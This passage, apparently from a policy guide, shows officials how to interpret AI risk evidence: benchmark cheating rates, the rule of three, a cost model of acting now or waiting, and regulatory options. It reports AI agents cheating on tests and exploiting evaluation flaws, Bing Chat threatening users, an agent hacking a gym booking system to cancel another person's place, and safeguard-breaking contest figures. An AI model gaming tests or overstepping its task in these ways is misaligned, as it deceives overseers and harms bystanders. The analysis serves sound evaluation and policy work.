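These rates are easier to interpret than incident counts because Gray Swan knows how many runs it did and tested every model on the same scenarios. Readers don't have to guess the denominator or which failures went unreported. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. Smaller gaps are less certain, since Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

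An average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A score of 4% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating constantly. Faisal says Astra cheats in 0.8% "of scenarios", which is impossible because even one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

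Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often agents cheat per opportunity, so its rates do not show how often they cheat when people use them at work. That depends first on how often an agent has the opportunity, which the benchmark does not measure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents have such opportunities many times a day, so even a small rate leads to frequent dishonesty. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent with ten opportunities a day would cheat about once every two and a half days, while an agent with one opportunity a month would cheat about once every two years.

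Employers may also give clearer instructions than the test did, or have someone check the work. Much of the cheating would do little damage, but some could be disastrous. The 62.8% figure is the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash took shortcuts on these tasks. A hurried reader might mistake it for the probability of losing control of the model, because Gray Swan lists the benchmark under "Loss of control".

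Cheating rates are quite different on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and a Grok model 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok on both tests, but the second-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, whereas five other models on Gray Swan's list scored 4.1% or less. The two organisations used different tasks and may have tested different versions of the models. An official can use either test to compare models, but should name the test when quoting a model's cheating rate.

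Changes between models need the same care. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in 475 runs of its hacking tests for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 independent runs, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so all three models could have the same underlying rate, even though a chart of the figures would look like progress followed by a setback.

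A rate also depends on how well testers detect cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed old test transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm the cases it found. NIST warned that its figures show what the tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A better tool would raise the rate even if the models stayed the same. Undetected cheating can also distort other indicators on the dashboard. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have a capability it lacks.

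Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its results by model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for signs of favouritism. They can't repeat the tests exactly, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to stop developers from training on them.

### What a record of no failures shows

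Sometimes the count on a dashboard is zero. For example, a developer might report that its model completed 300 test runs without a failure, and a reader may conclude that the model is safe.

If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record becomes a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

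Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate might be zero, but the test is also compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

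The same reasoning applies to periods of time. No AI-assisted biological attack is on the public record in the roughly four years since ChatGPT became available. If such attacks happened at random at a constant rate, four years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months. There are good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, including how rare biological attacks were before AI, but the four years without an attack add little to them. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because most of those years passed before today's models existed.

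The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs were 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so *n* is 25 and the bound is about 12%. The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles.

Results from one of Gray Swan's public contests suggest that attempts to break models' safeguards can be far from independent. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them worked. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and if every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill probably mattered too. An average over all the attempts would greatly understate what the most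 skilled attackers could do.

Repeating a test cannot correct for differences between the test and real use. The rule of three treats test runs as a random sample of real uses. Suppose 95% of real uses resemble the test and never fail, while the other 5% involve something the test left out, such as internet access, and fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. A developer could still run the test a million times without seeing a failure. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of three failures in a million uses, which is about 3,300 times too low.

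A register with no incidents is harder still to interpret, because nobody knows *n*, the number of trials. If a technology causes ten harms a year on average and people report one in ten, the register will record nothing in more than a third of years. An empty register is better evidence that no harm has occurred when the harm would be hard to hide. A biological attack that killed thousands would probably come to light, so having none on record is fairly good evidence that none has happened. It doesn't show how many people have tried, and if nobody has, there are no trials from which to calculate a bound.

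### Checks before quoting a trend

1. **Find the denominator.** If the dashboard doesn't divide by use, quote the number as a count of reports. An estimate of use may be too rough to help. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* advises analysts to give no trend if the plausible range for harm or use spans more than a factor of 100. Its own attempts to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams ended without an answer.

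2. **Separate the incidents by severity and size.** MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This is more worrying than a rise in minor cases, but Mylius advised readers to treat the tool's trends as illustrative until he had done more validation. A single entry can also describe one death or thousands of conversations. When the chatbot researchers searched the AI Incident Database, they found two relevant entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to at least 10,014, almost entirely because of two entries about large groups of users or chatbots.

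3. **Remove the duplicates and roundups.** The same researchers found eight matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed repeats and articles that combined several stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, four cases would fall at least that heavily in the second year about 31% of the time. Some disagreements will remain after the cleaning, because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, people have not settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The dashboard should state its rule and keep to it.

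4. **Count hazards apart from incidents.** In April 2026, adding the OECD monitor's hazards to its incidents would have raised the total by 58%. Hazards may give early warning, so they deserve a line of their own.

5. **Look for changes of method.** A jump in the OECD monitor's count around November 2024, for example, may come from its switch to new software. The publisher can check by running both methods on the same few months, then marking the change on the chart. Test dashboards need this too. Gray Swan already has a second version of one of its benchmarks, and a score from the new version is comparable with an old one only if some models have taken both.

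## Comparing the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting

An official who has a documented warning about an AI risk, but no proven incident, can adopt a measure now or wait until an incident happens. A simple model of expected losses can compare the two choices. Nobody can estimate its inputs with much confidence, but it shows which facts the choice depends on. People who argue over "evidence-based AI policy" are often disagreeing about one of those facts.

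### If an incident always prompts the measure

The model has five quantities. Losses are in billions of dollars, with deaths converted into money:

- *p* is the probability that the risk is real, meaning that an incident will happen if nobody acts;
- *C* is the cost of the measure, including any benefits people lose because of it;
- *F* is the loss in the first incident;
- *L* is the later loss if the government never adopts the measure;
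- *r* is the share of that later loss that the measure averts.

Assume for now that acting early also prevents the first incident, and that an incident always leads the government to adopt the measure.

A government that acts now pays *C* whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, the part of the later loss that the measure can't avert still happens:

cost of acting now = *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

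A government that waits pays nothing if the risk isn't real. If it is real, the government suffers the first incident, adopts the measure and then suffers the same remainder:

cost of waiting = *p*[*F* + *C* + (1 − *r*)*L*]

The term *p*(1 − *r*)*L* is in both expressions, so it cancels. Acting now is cheaper when *C* < *p*(*F* + *C*), or

*p* > *C*/(*F* + *C*)

If the measure costs 2 and the first incident costs 3, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If the first incident costs 98, it is 2%.

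The government ends up with the same measure either way, so the later loss no longer affects the comparison, and waiting adds only the harm from the first incident. When that harm is small, waiting makes sense. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man whose AI agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place to get him into a full Pilates class. A government would lose little by letting a few such cases happen before it wrote rules for booking agents. Waiting for a biological attack would be different, because the first one might be the catastrophe.

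### If the government may not respond

Governments don't always act after an incident. Let *d* be the probability that the first incident prompts the measure. If it doesn't, the country suffers the whole of the later loss:

cost of waiting = *p*[*F* + *d*(*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*) + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Now subtract *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from the cost of each choice. Acting now is left with a cost of *C*. After an incident, a government that responds has *C* still to pay, while one that doesn't respond loses the extra *rL* that the measure would have averted. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

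*C* < *p*[*F* + *dC* + (1 − *d*)*rL*]

If *C* = 2 and *F* = 3 as before, with *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4 and *L* = 500, the bracket is 3 + 1 + 100 = 104 and the threshold is 2/104, or about 2%. With these values, a first incident costing only 3 justifies early action almost as easily as one costing 98 did before.

The threshold is very sensitive to small doubts about the government's response:

| Chance that the incident prompts the measure | Acting now is cheaper if *p* is above |
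|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 99% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 0% | 1% |

Suppose the risk has a 10% chance of being real. Acting now has an expected cost of 32. Waiting has an expected cost of 30.5 if the government is certain to respond and 40.4 if it has an even chance of responding. Two officials who agree about the technology could still disagree about whether to act now, because one of them trusts the legislature more to respond.

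The Hugging Face breach offers some recent evidence about *d*, because it drew a lot of attention although little damage from it is known. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states had begun inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (dpa-AFX) reported that 22 countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must remain under human direction and control.

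But inquiries and declarations aren't policy measures, and incidents can also prompt the wrong measure. Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators who concentrate on how the AI behaved, rather than on the testing environment and management's decisions, will help build OpenAI's defence. If this worry is justified, governments could respond energetically and still prevent very little of the later loss.

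The size of the first incident probably matters too. Governments are more likely to respond to a thousand deaths than to some stolen credentials, so *d* should rise with *F*. This does little to support waiting, since the incidents most likely to prompt action are also the most harmful.

The assumption that early action prevents the first incident is optimistic. If the measure also averted only 40% of the loss from the first incident, the threshold would rise from 40% to about 63% for a government that always responds. For a government with an even chance of responding, it would stay at about 2%, because the later loss dominates.

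### What a government can learn by waiting

The comparison so far leaves out the chance that a study will settle whether the risk is real before an incident happens. If the study showed that it wasn't, a government that had waited would save the cost of the measure.

Let *q* be the probability that, if the risk is real, research establishes this before any incident and the government acts on the answer. Write *W* for the bracket in the last condition, which was 104 in the example. Acting now is cheaper when

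*C* < *p*[*qC* + (1 − *q*)*W*]

The threshold rises from about 2% to about 4% if useful research has an even chance of arriving in time, and to 16% if the chance is 90%. If the research were certain to arrive in time, waiting would never cost more than acting.

Research can save the cost of the measure only if the risk isn't real, so the expected saving is at most (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the risk is real and *C* is the cost of the measure. If *p* is 10% and *C* is 2, that maximum is 1.8, while the expected extra loss from waiting is 5.1 if the research has an even chance of being useful. Waiting for evidence is worth most when the measure is expensive and the evidence is likely to come soon.

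The laboratory trial of novices was too small to settle its question and tested models that soon went out of date, which shows how hard it is to get a high *q*. Incidents are also an imperfect source of evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. A government that waits without paying for research or collecting reports has little reason to expect any value from learning.

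### Measures that are hard to undo

Acting early also has a cost that the model has left out. If the risk isn't real and the government can't easily repeal the measure, the country goes on paying for it. Call this extra cost *K*. It arises only when the warning was false, with probability 1 − *p*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*W* + *K*)

With *K* = 10, the 2% threshold rises to about 11%, and the original 40% threshold rises to 80%. If a government could repeal the measure early and save half its cost, *K* would be −1 and the thresholds would fall to about 1% and 25%. Officials who disagree about the size of a risk may still be able to agree on a measure if it is easy to repeal.

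A measure can also be bad because it addresses a real danger poorly and blocks a better measure. Suppose an early measure that the government can't replace would avert 40% of the later loss, and one designed after the incident would avert 60%. Waiting then costs less, however likely the risk is, as long as the incident has more than about a 68% chance of prompting the better measure. This is the strongest version of the worry about "entrenching ineffective interventions" in the evidence dilemma, and it applies even when the danger is real.

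The reverse can happen if delay makes a measure less effective. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Panel warned in July that clear evidence may reach governments too late for them to use it. If the late measure averts only 20% of the later loss, perhaps because dangerous models are already on thousands of private computers, the threshold is about 2% even if the government is certain to respond. The Straits Times quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising". That would be true if late measures were becoming less effective or first incidents more damaging, but it doesn't follow merely from AI becoming more capable.

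### The case for a high standard of evidence

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised it in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) when discussing artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can). They called estimating its risk "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check a prediction against.

Forecasts of AI risk can differ enough to change whether a policymaker should act now or wait. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If a measure were justified only when the risk exceeded 2%, policymakers who relied on the experts' median would act and those who relied on the superforecasters' would wait, and no experiment could show which estimate was right.

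The usual reply is that an official who waits has also made a judgement about *p*, even if only implicitly. Rejecting a measure with a 2% threshold makes sense only if the risk is less likely than that. This is correct, but it doesn't make the estimate any better. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The model also supports these policies, because *C* is then zero or less and *p* has no threshold to meet. But the model doesn't help with costly policies that would be worthwhile only if the danger is real, and most of the disagreement is about those.

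Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They didn't ask for proof before every measure, and in the model one would expect their demand when *C* and *K* are large. They also called for research on the risks, a list of possible interventions, and a plan for which responses would suit which circumstances.

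In 2024 others used similar language against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties and other severe harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

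### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's **marginal risk**, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. His firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in how they are regulated.

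The idea of marginal risk is sound. Suppose criminals would commit 100 frauds a year with the tools they already have and 130 with AI. The marginal risk is 30 frauds. A regulator who attributed all 130 to AI would overstate the benefit of restricting it by more than a factor of four. Likewise, the relevant figure in the laboratory trial's cell-growing task is the gap of 13.5 percentage points between the groups' success rates, rather than the AI group's success rate alone.

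How much risk a new model adds depends on which existing tools it is compared with. If the comparison is always with last year's AI, each model may add very little while the total risk grows. Ten successive models that each raised a novice's chance of success by 5% would together raise it by 63%. Comparing each model with the internet alone avoids this problem. AI can also add risk without making anything newly possible, by letting one person do cheaply what used to take a team.

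Governments may still have reason to act when the marginal risk from AI is small. If biological attacks were already a serious danger without AI, stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders could be worth their cost for that reason alone. Marginal risk is most useful for deciding whether AI is the right thing to restrict.

Casado's rule works well when someone can measure marginal risk in a reasonable time. But for weapons, the most informative experiments may be illegal, so a government that waited for their results might never act.

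### The case that the evidence is biased

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the evidence available today is unrepresentative, so an official who relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. In the model, a lack of published evidence makes *p* look lower than it is.

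One cause is selective disclosure. In early 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Selective disclosure can also make problems look rarer than they are. Suppose a company runs 20 tests and half the results are worrying. If it publishes all ten reassuring results but only three of the worrying ones, readers will think 23% of the tests went badly.

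Companies also have a legal reason not to document risks. Casper and colleagues quote advice from lawyers that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help an opponent in court. A developer who follows such advice will have fewer worrying documents, whether or not its product is safe, so officials who wait for those documents before acting may wait a long time.

Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler biases remain in how it describes them. A regulator who tested only for hostile statements would think developers had nearly solved the problem.

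Rare disasters may leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine clean flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record should not have reassured anyone. The example is awkward both for those who would act now and for those who would wait, because engineers already had evidence of trouble with the rocket's seals. They argued against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. The managers asked for proof that the launch was dangerous when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

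Finally, the industry that regulation would affect helps produce the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology firms. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Failing to disclose these ties was a real lapse, but it has no bearing on whether the article's argument is right.

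Industry bias can also make risks look worse than they are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have always had an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. Thickstun thinks the hype attracts investment, and that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that put the major AI companies at the centre of oversight. To correct for the industry's influence, officials therefore do better to find out which results a company had a choice about publishing than to assume that every risk is worse than it looks.

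### What the tobacco precedent shows

Casper and colleagues print three hard-to-distinguish statements urging caution about regulation and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the third is from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and colleagues about AI.

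They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. Green later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The similarity of the statements shows that people can use a reasonable-sounding demand for evidence dishonestly. It doesn't show that anyone is doing so now, because an honest person facing weak evidence would use the same words. The evidence on smoking was also far stronger than the evidence that AI can help a novice build a biological weapon. By 1965, large studies had been linking smoking to lung cancer for 15 years, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that it caused the disease in men. The tobacco companies were denying a harm that had already killed a great many people.

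Tobacco is better evidence about *d*. Governments were slow to adopt effective measures despite many years of mass death, partly because the industry worked hard to prevent such measures and partly because no single death could settle the matter. This is a reason to doubt that governments will act once AI has caused harm, particularly if the harm is gradual, such as chatbots' effect on mental health.

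The ozone layer is a closer precedent for acting before damage appears. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists had proposed a mechanism that others could test, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the gas in spray cans. How people might lose control of AI is less settled, and some of the proposed measures would cost much more than replacing that gas.

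### How the two sides have moved

Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since answered several of these criticisms. They accept that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty to delay action, and say policymakers should not sit idle while the evidence is incomplete. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, make companies disclose more to the public and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Several of the group now disclose their company ties.

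These proposals are close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. They had argued that although limited understanding can justify postponing restrictions on what developers may do, it is a reason to require them to document and report their work. They also answered the objection that such requirements would lead to heavier rules, writing that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers. This is a good reply if policymakers interpret the information well, but that is hard to assume given the history of the 77% figure.

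Newsom has moved in a similar direction. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed some of their views since the 2026 incidents. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all co-authored the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues, so they can evidently agree on how to describe the evidence.

This agreement does not extend to more restrictive measures. Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. In the model, this amounts to making *L* so large that almost any probability justifies action. But the same reasoning justifies every measure that might reduce the risk, including measures that conflict. One person could use it to support stopping AI research, and another to support speeding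 up research on defences. The official still needs to know which measure works, and increasing *L* doesn't help determine that.

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks, and he called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licensing system could be expensive and hard to repeal, so justifying it requires a higher *p* or a larger loss than justifying a reporting rule.

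Two days earlier, Bengio had been more guarded about the science. A former Anthropic employee had just said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When asked about such statements, Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who also sits on the UN Panel, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". A person can consistently think that the evidence is uncertain and that governments should license AI anyway, because the case for licensing depends on the losses as well as on *p*.

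### The precautionary principle

People who favour acting on incomplete evidence often appeal to the **precautionary principle**. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

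The Rio principle is weaker than many people suppose. It applies only when the threat is serious or irreversible and the measure is cost-effective. Even then, it only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. An official may still reject a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work. In the model, officials may not treat *p* as zero just because it is uncertain, but they may still weigh *C* and *r*.

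Stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists and campaigners, put the burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially harmful. An AI developer would then have to show that its model was acceptably safe, and Bengio's remark that science can't guarantee the absence of catastrophic harm might be enough to block a release. Another version covers only risks of total ruin, on the grounds that small chances add up if people keep taking them. A 1% chance of ruin each year comes to 63% over a century. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of argument for AI, since it still needs some reason to think that the annual chance is 1% and not one in a billion.

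The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. For example, blocking an AI model with extensive virology knowledge might prevent an attack but might also delay a vaccine. Sunstein argued that people think the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

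The model can include Sunstein's point by counting the delayed vaccine as part of *C*. If that raised the cost of the measure from 2 to 20, the threshold would rise from 40% to 87% for a government that always responds to incidents, and from 2% to 18% for one with an even chance of responding. His objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which already requires measures to be cost-effective and which he did not dispute. He also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which governments take special care to avoid the worst outcome but still consider the cost.

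The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its summary page that its brief on the Hugging Face breach reviews approaches from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options, "rather than issuing recommendations". This fits the Panel's mandate, which its July report describes as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Some press accounts say that the brief invokes the precautionary principle, but the Panel's official descriptions don't support this, and its press release never mentions the principle.

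The press release comes closest to the precautionary principle when it says that the brief doesn't treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A journalist could easily confuse the two, but this statement concerns what to believe and, unlike the Rio principle, doesn't address what to do. Someone could accept it and still think that every available measure costs too much. An official who wants to cite the Panel in support of precaution should quote the exact sentence from the brief rather than rely on a news report.

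### How often precaution is a false alarm

In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms, meaning dangers that later proved imaginary, and found that only four involved needless regulation. In many of the others the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it, and in some the government had never regulated at all.

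The 88 cases were alleged false alarms, not a sample of all precautionary measures, so the 4 that proved real don't show that only about 5% of precautionary measures are false alarms. The true rate could be lower, because critics had no reason to list the successes, or higher, because false alarms are so hard to discover. The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but officials can't get a value for *p* from it.

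The four genuine cases still show the harm a false alarm can do. One concerned food irradiation and another a disease of maize. A third began in 1976, when US health officials feared a deadly epidemic of swine flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people in a few months. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

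The remaining case was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. US regulators proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The mistake took 23 years to correct, but people could buy saccharin throughout, whereas the vaccinations could not be undone.

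## Choosing a measure that fits the evidence

Acting now and waiting for an incident are the ends of a range, and most of the measures that governments consider lie between them. An official who fears that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon could do any of the following, listed from the least to the most restrictive for developers:

1. pay for a larger trial of novices using current models;
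2. require developers to report the results of their own weapons tests;
3. require an outside organisation to repeat those tests;
4. require safeguards on any model that scores above an agreed level;
5. forbid the release of a model until its developer has shown that it is safe.

The evidence is mainly tests that can't rule the danger out and one reassuring trial that was too small and used older models. That is enough to justify research, reporting and outside testing, which would help settle the question. Whether it justifies compulsory safeguards depends on how much they would hamper legitimate biologists. A ban on release would need much stronger evidence, or a belief that the possible losses are so large that even a small probability of them justifies a ban.

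### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish **substantive regulation**, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from **process regulation**, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but not always a decisive one. A government has to know which activity is dangerous before it can sensibly ban it. If it guesses wrong, people lose a useful product and nobody is safer. A reporting rule doesn't require that knowledge, and the reports help the government acquire it. The less officials know, the more they can expect to learn, so ignorance strengthens the case for process regulation. In the model of expected losses, such rules usually cost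 less, are easier to repeal and make useful evidence more likely to arrive before an incident.

Mistakes also do less harm under a process rule. Suppose a law covers all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, including a harmless one. If the law only requires registration, the developer fills in some unnecessary forms, but if it forbids release, the public loses the model. Casper and colleagues therefore defend thresholds based on computing power or cost for purposes such as registration, while accepting that they are poor measures of danger. Their defence doesn't address the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and escapes either law.

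A more basic limit of process regulation is that it doesn't prevent harm directly. A developer could document that its model helps people make weapons and then release it anyway. The government would have better evidence, but the danger would be the same. Process rules therefore fit best when officials will have time to act on what they learn.

The boundary between the two kinds of rule is not always clear. Casper and colleagues propose that developers document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down. A law requiring such a procedure would go further, and a law allowing officials to order a shutdown would clearly be substantive. A compulsory safety test also becomes a substantive rule if developers may not release a model that fails it.

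### The 15 objectives

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for governments that want better evidence. None depends on a particular risk, so a legislature could adopt them without first deciding whether to worry more about weapons, fraud or loss of control.

| Type | What governments would set up or require |
|---|---|
| Institutions (1) | A public institute to study risks, test systems and recommend good practice |
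| Documentation (9) | Registration of the most capable systems; their intended uses and basic facts such as size; the developer's own risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability (2) | Redacted documents for the public and full ones for regulators; a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
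| Tracing and reporting problems (3) | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

The accountability measures are meant to make developers take the documentation seriously. Companies now have a legal reason to avoid putting hazards in writing. If every developer has to document hazards, and a court can compare the documents, a careless risk assessment becomes a legal danger too. Casper and colleagues hope that developers would then compete to show the best practice. That will happen only if regulators, courts or researchers read the documents.

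A February 2025 comparison checked the laws of six countries and the EU against the list of objectives. By its count, the EU had fully met nine and partly met five, while the United States had fully met only one, by having an AI safety institute. None of the seven jurisdictions let courts compare developers' documents.

### Objections on burden and gradual overreach

Casper and colleagues respond to the criticism that 15 sets of requirements would be too burdensome. They say that documentation is generally much less burdensome than a restriction, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about transparency rules in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, where they say that companies already produce much of the information for their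 own use.

These replies are convincing for large developers but less so for small ones, which may have no staff to do the work. A legal duty also takes more work than a voluntary commitment to do the same thing, because lawyers will check every document that could lead to a penalty. A legislature can reduce the burden by exempting small companies. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that a small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, so an exemption based on staff numbers could leave out an important developer.

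The other main objection is the fear of gradual overreach, in which paperwork requirements later lead to restrictions and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can harm companies, but reply that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. However, a new agency may also seek more powers simply because it exists, whatever the reports contain. Later events in California offer some evidence about which of these happens.

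### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

A government that doesn't want to restrict AI today can decide in advance what evidence would lead it to act. Under an **if-then commitment**, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must add safeguards, delay its release or stop training it. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because those who think the danger is distant also expect the rule to impose little burden for now. Committing in advance also reduces the risk that a government will see the evidence it was waiting for and still fail to respond.

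AI companies adopted the idea before governments did. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. Bommasani and colleagues quote the company's February warning that its next model might well need these protections. Three months later, Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

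Google's main threshold for cyberattacks is reached when a model cuts the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google also set a lower "early warning" threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only the lower one, which meant that a later version might reach the main threshold within months. The gap between the two has to allow for progress between tests, or a model could pass the main threshold before anyone had received a warning. If the main threshold is a score of 80, and models improve by up to 15 points from one test to the next, the warning threshold should be no higher than 65.

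An if-then commitment can fail because its condition is vague. The novice trial's central estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4. Anthropic's phrase doesn't settle whether that would be significant help, so the company would have to decide, and it would lose money if it decided yes. Google's factor of ten is clearer, although people could still disagree about how to measure the resources an attack needs.

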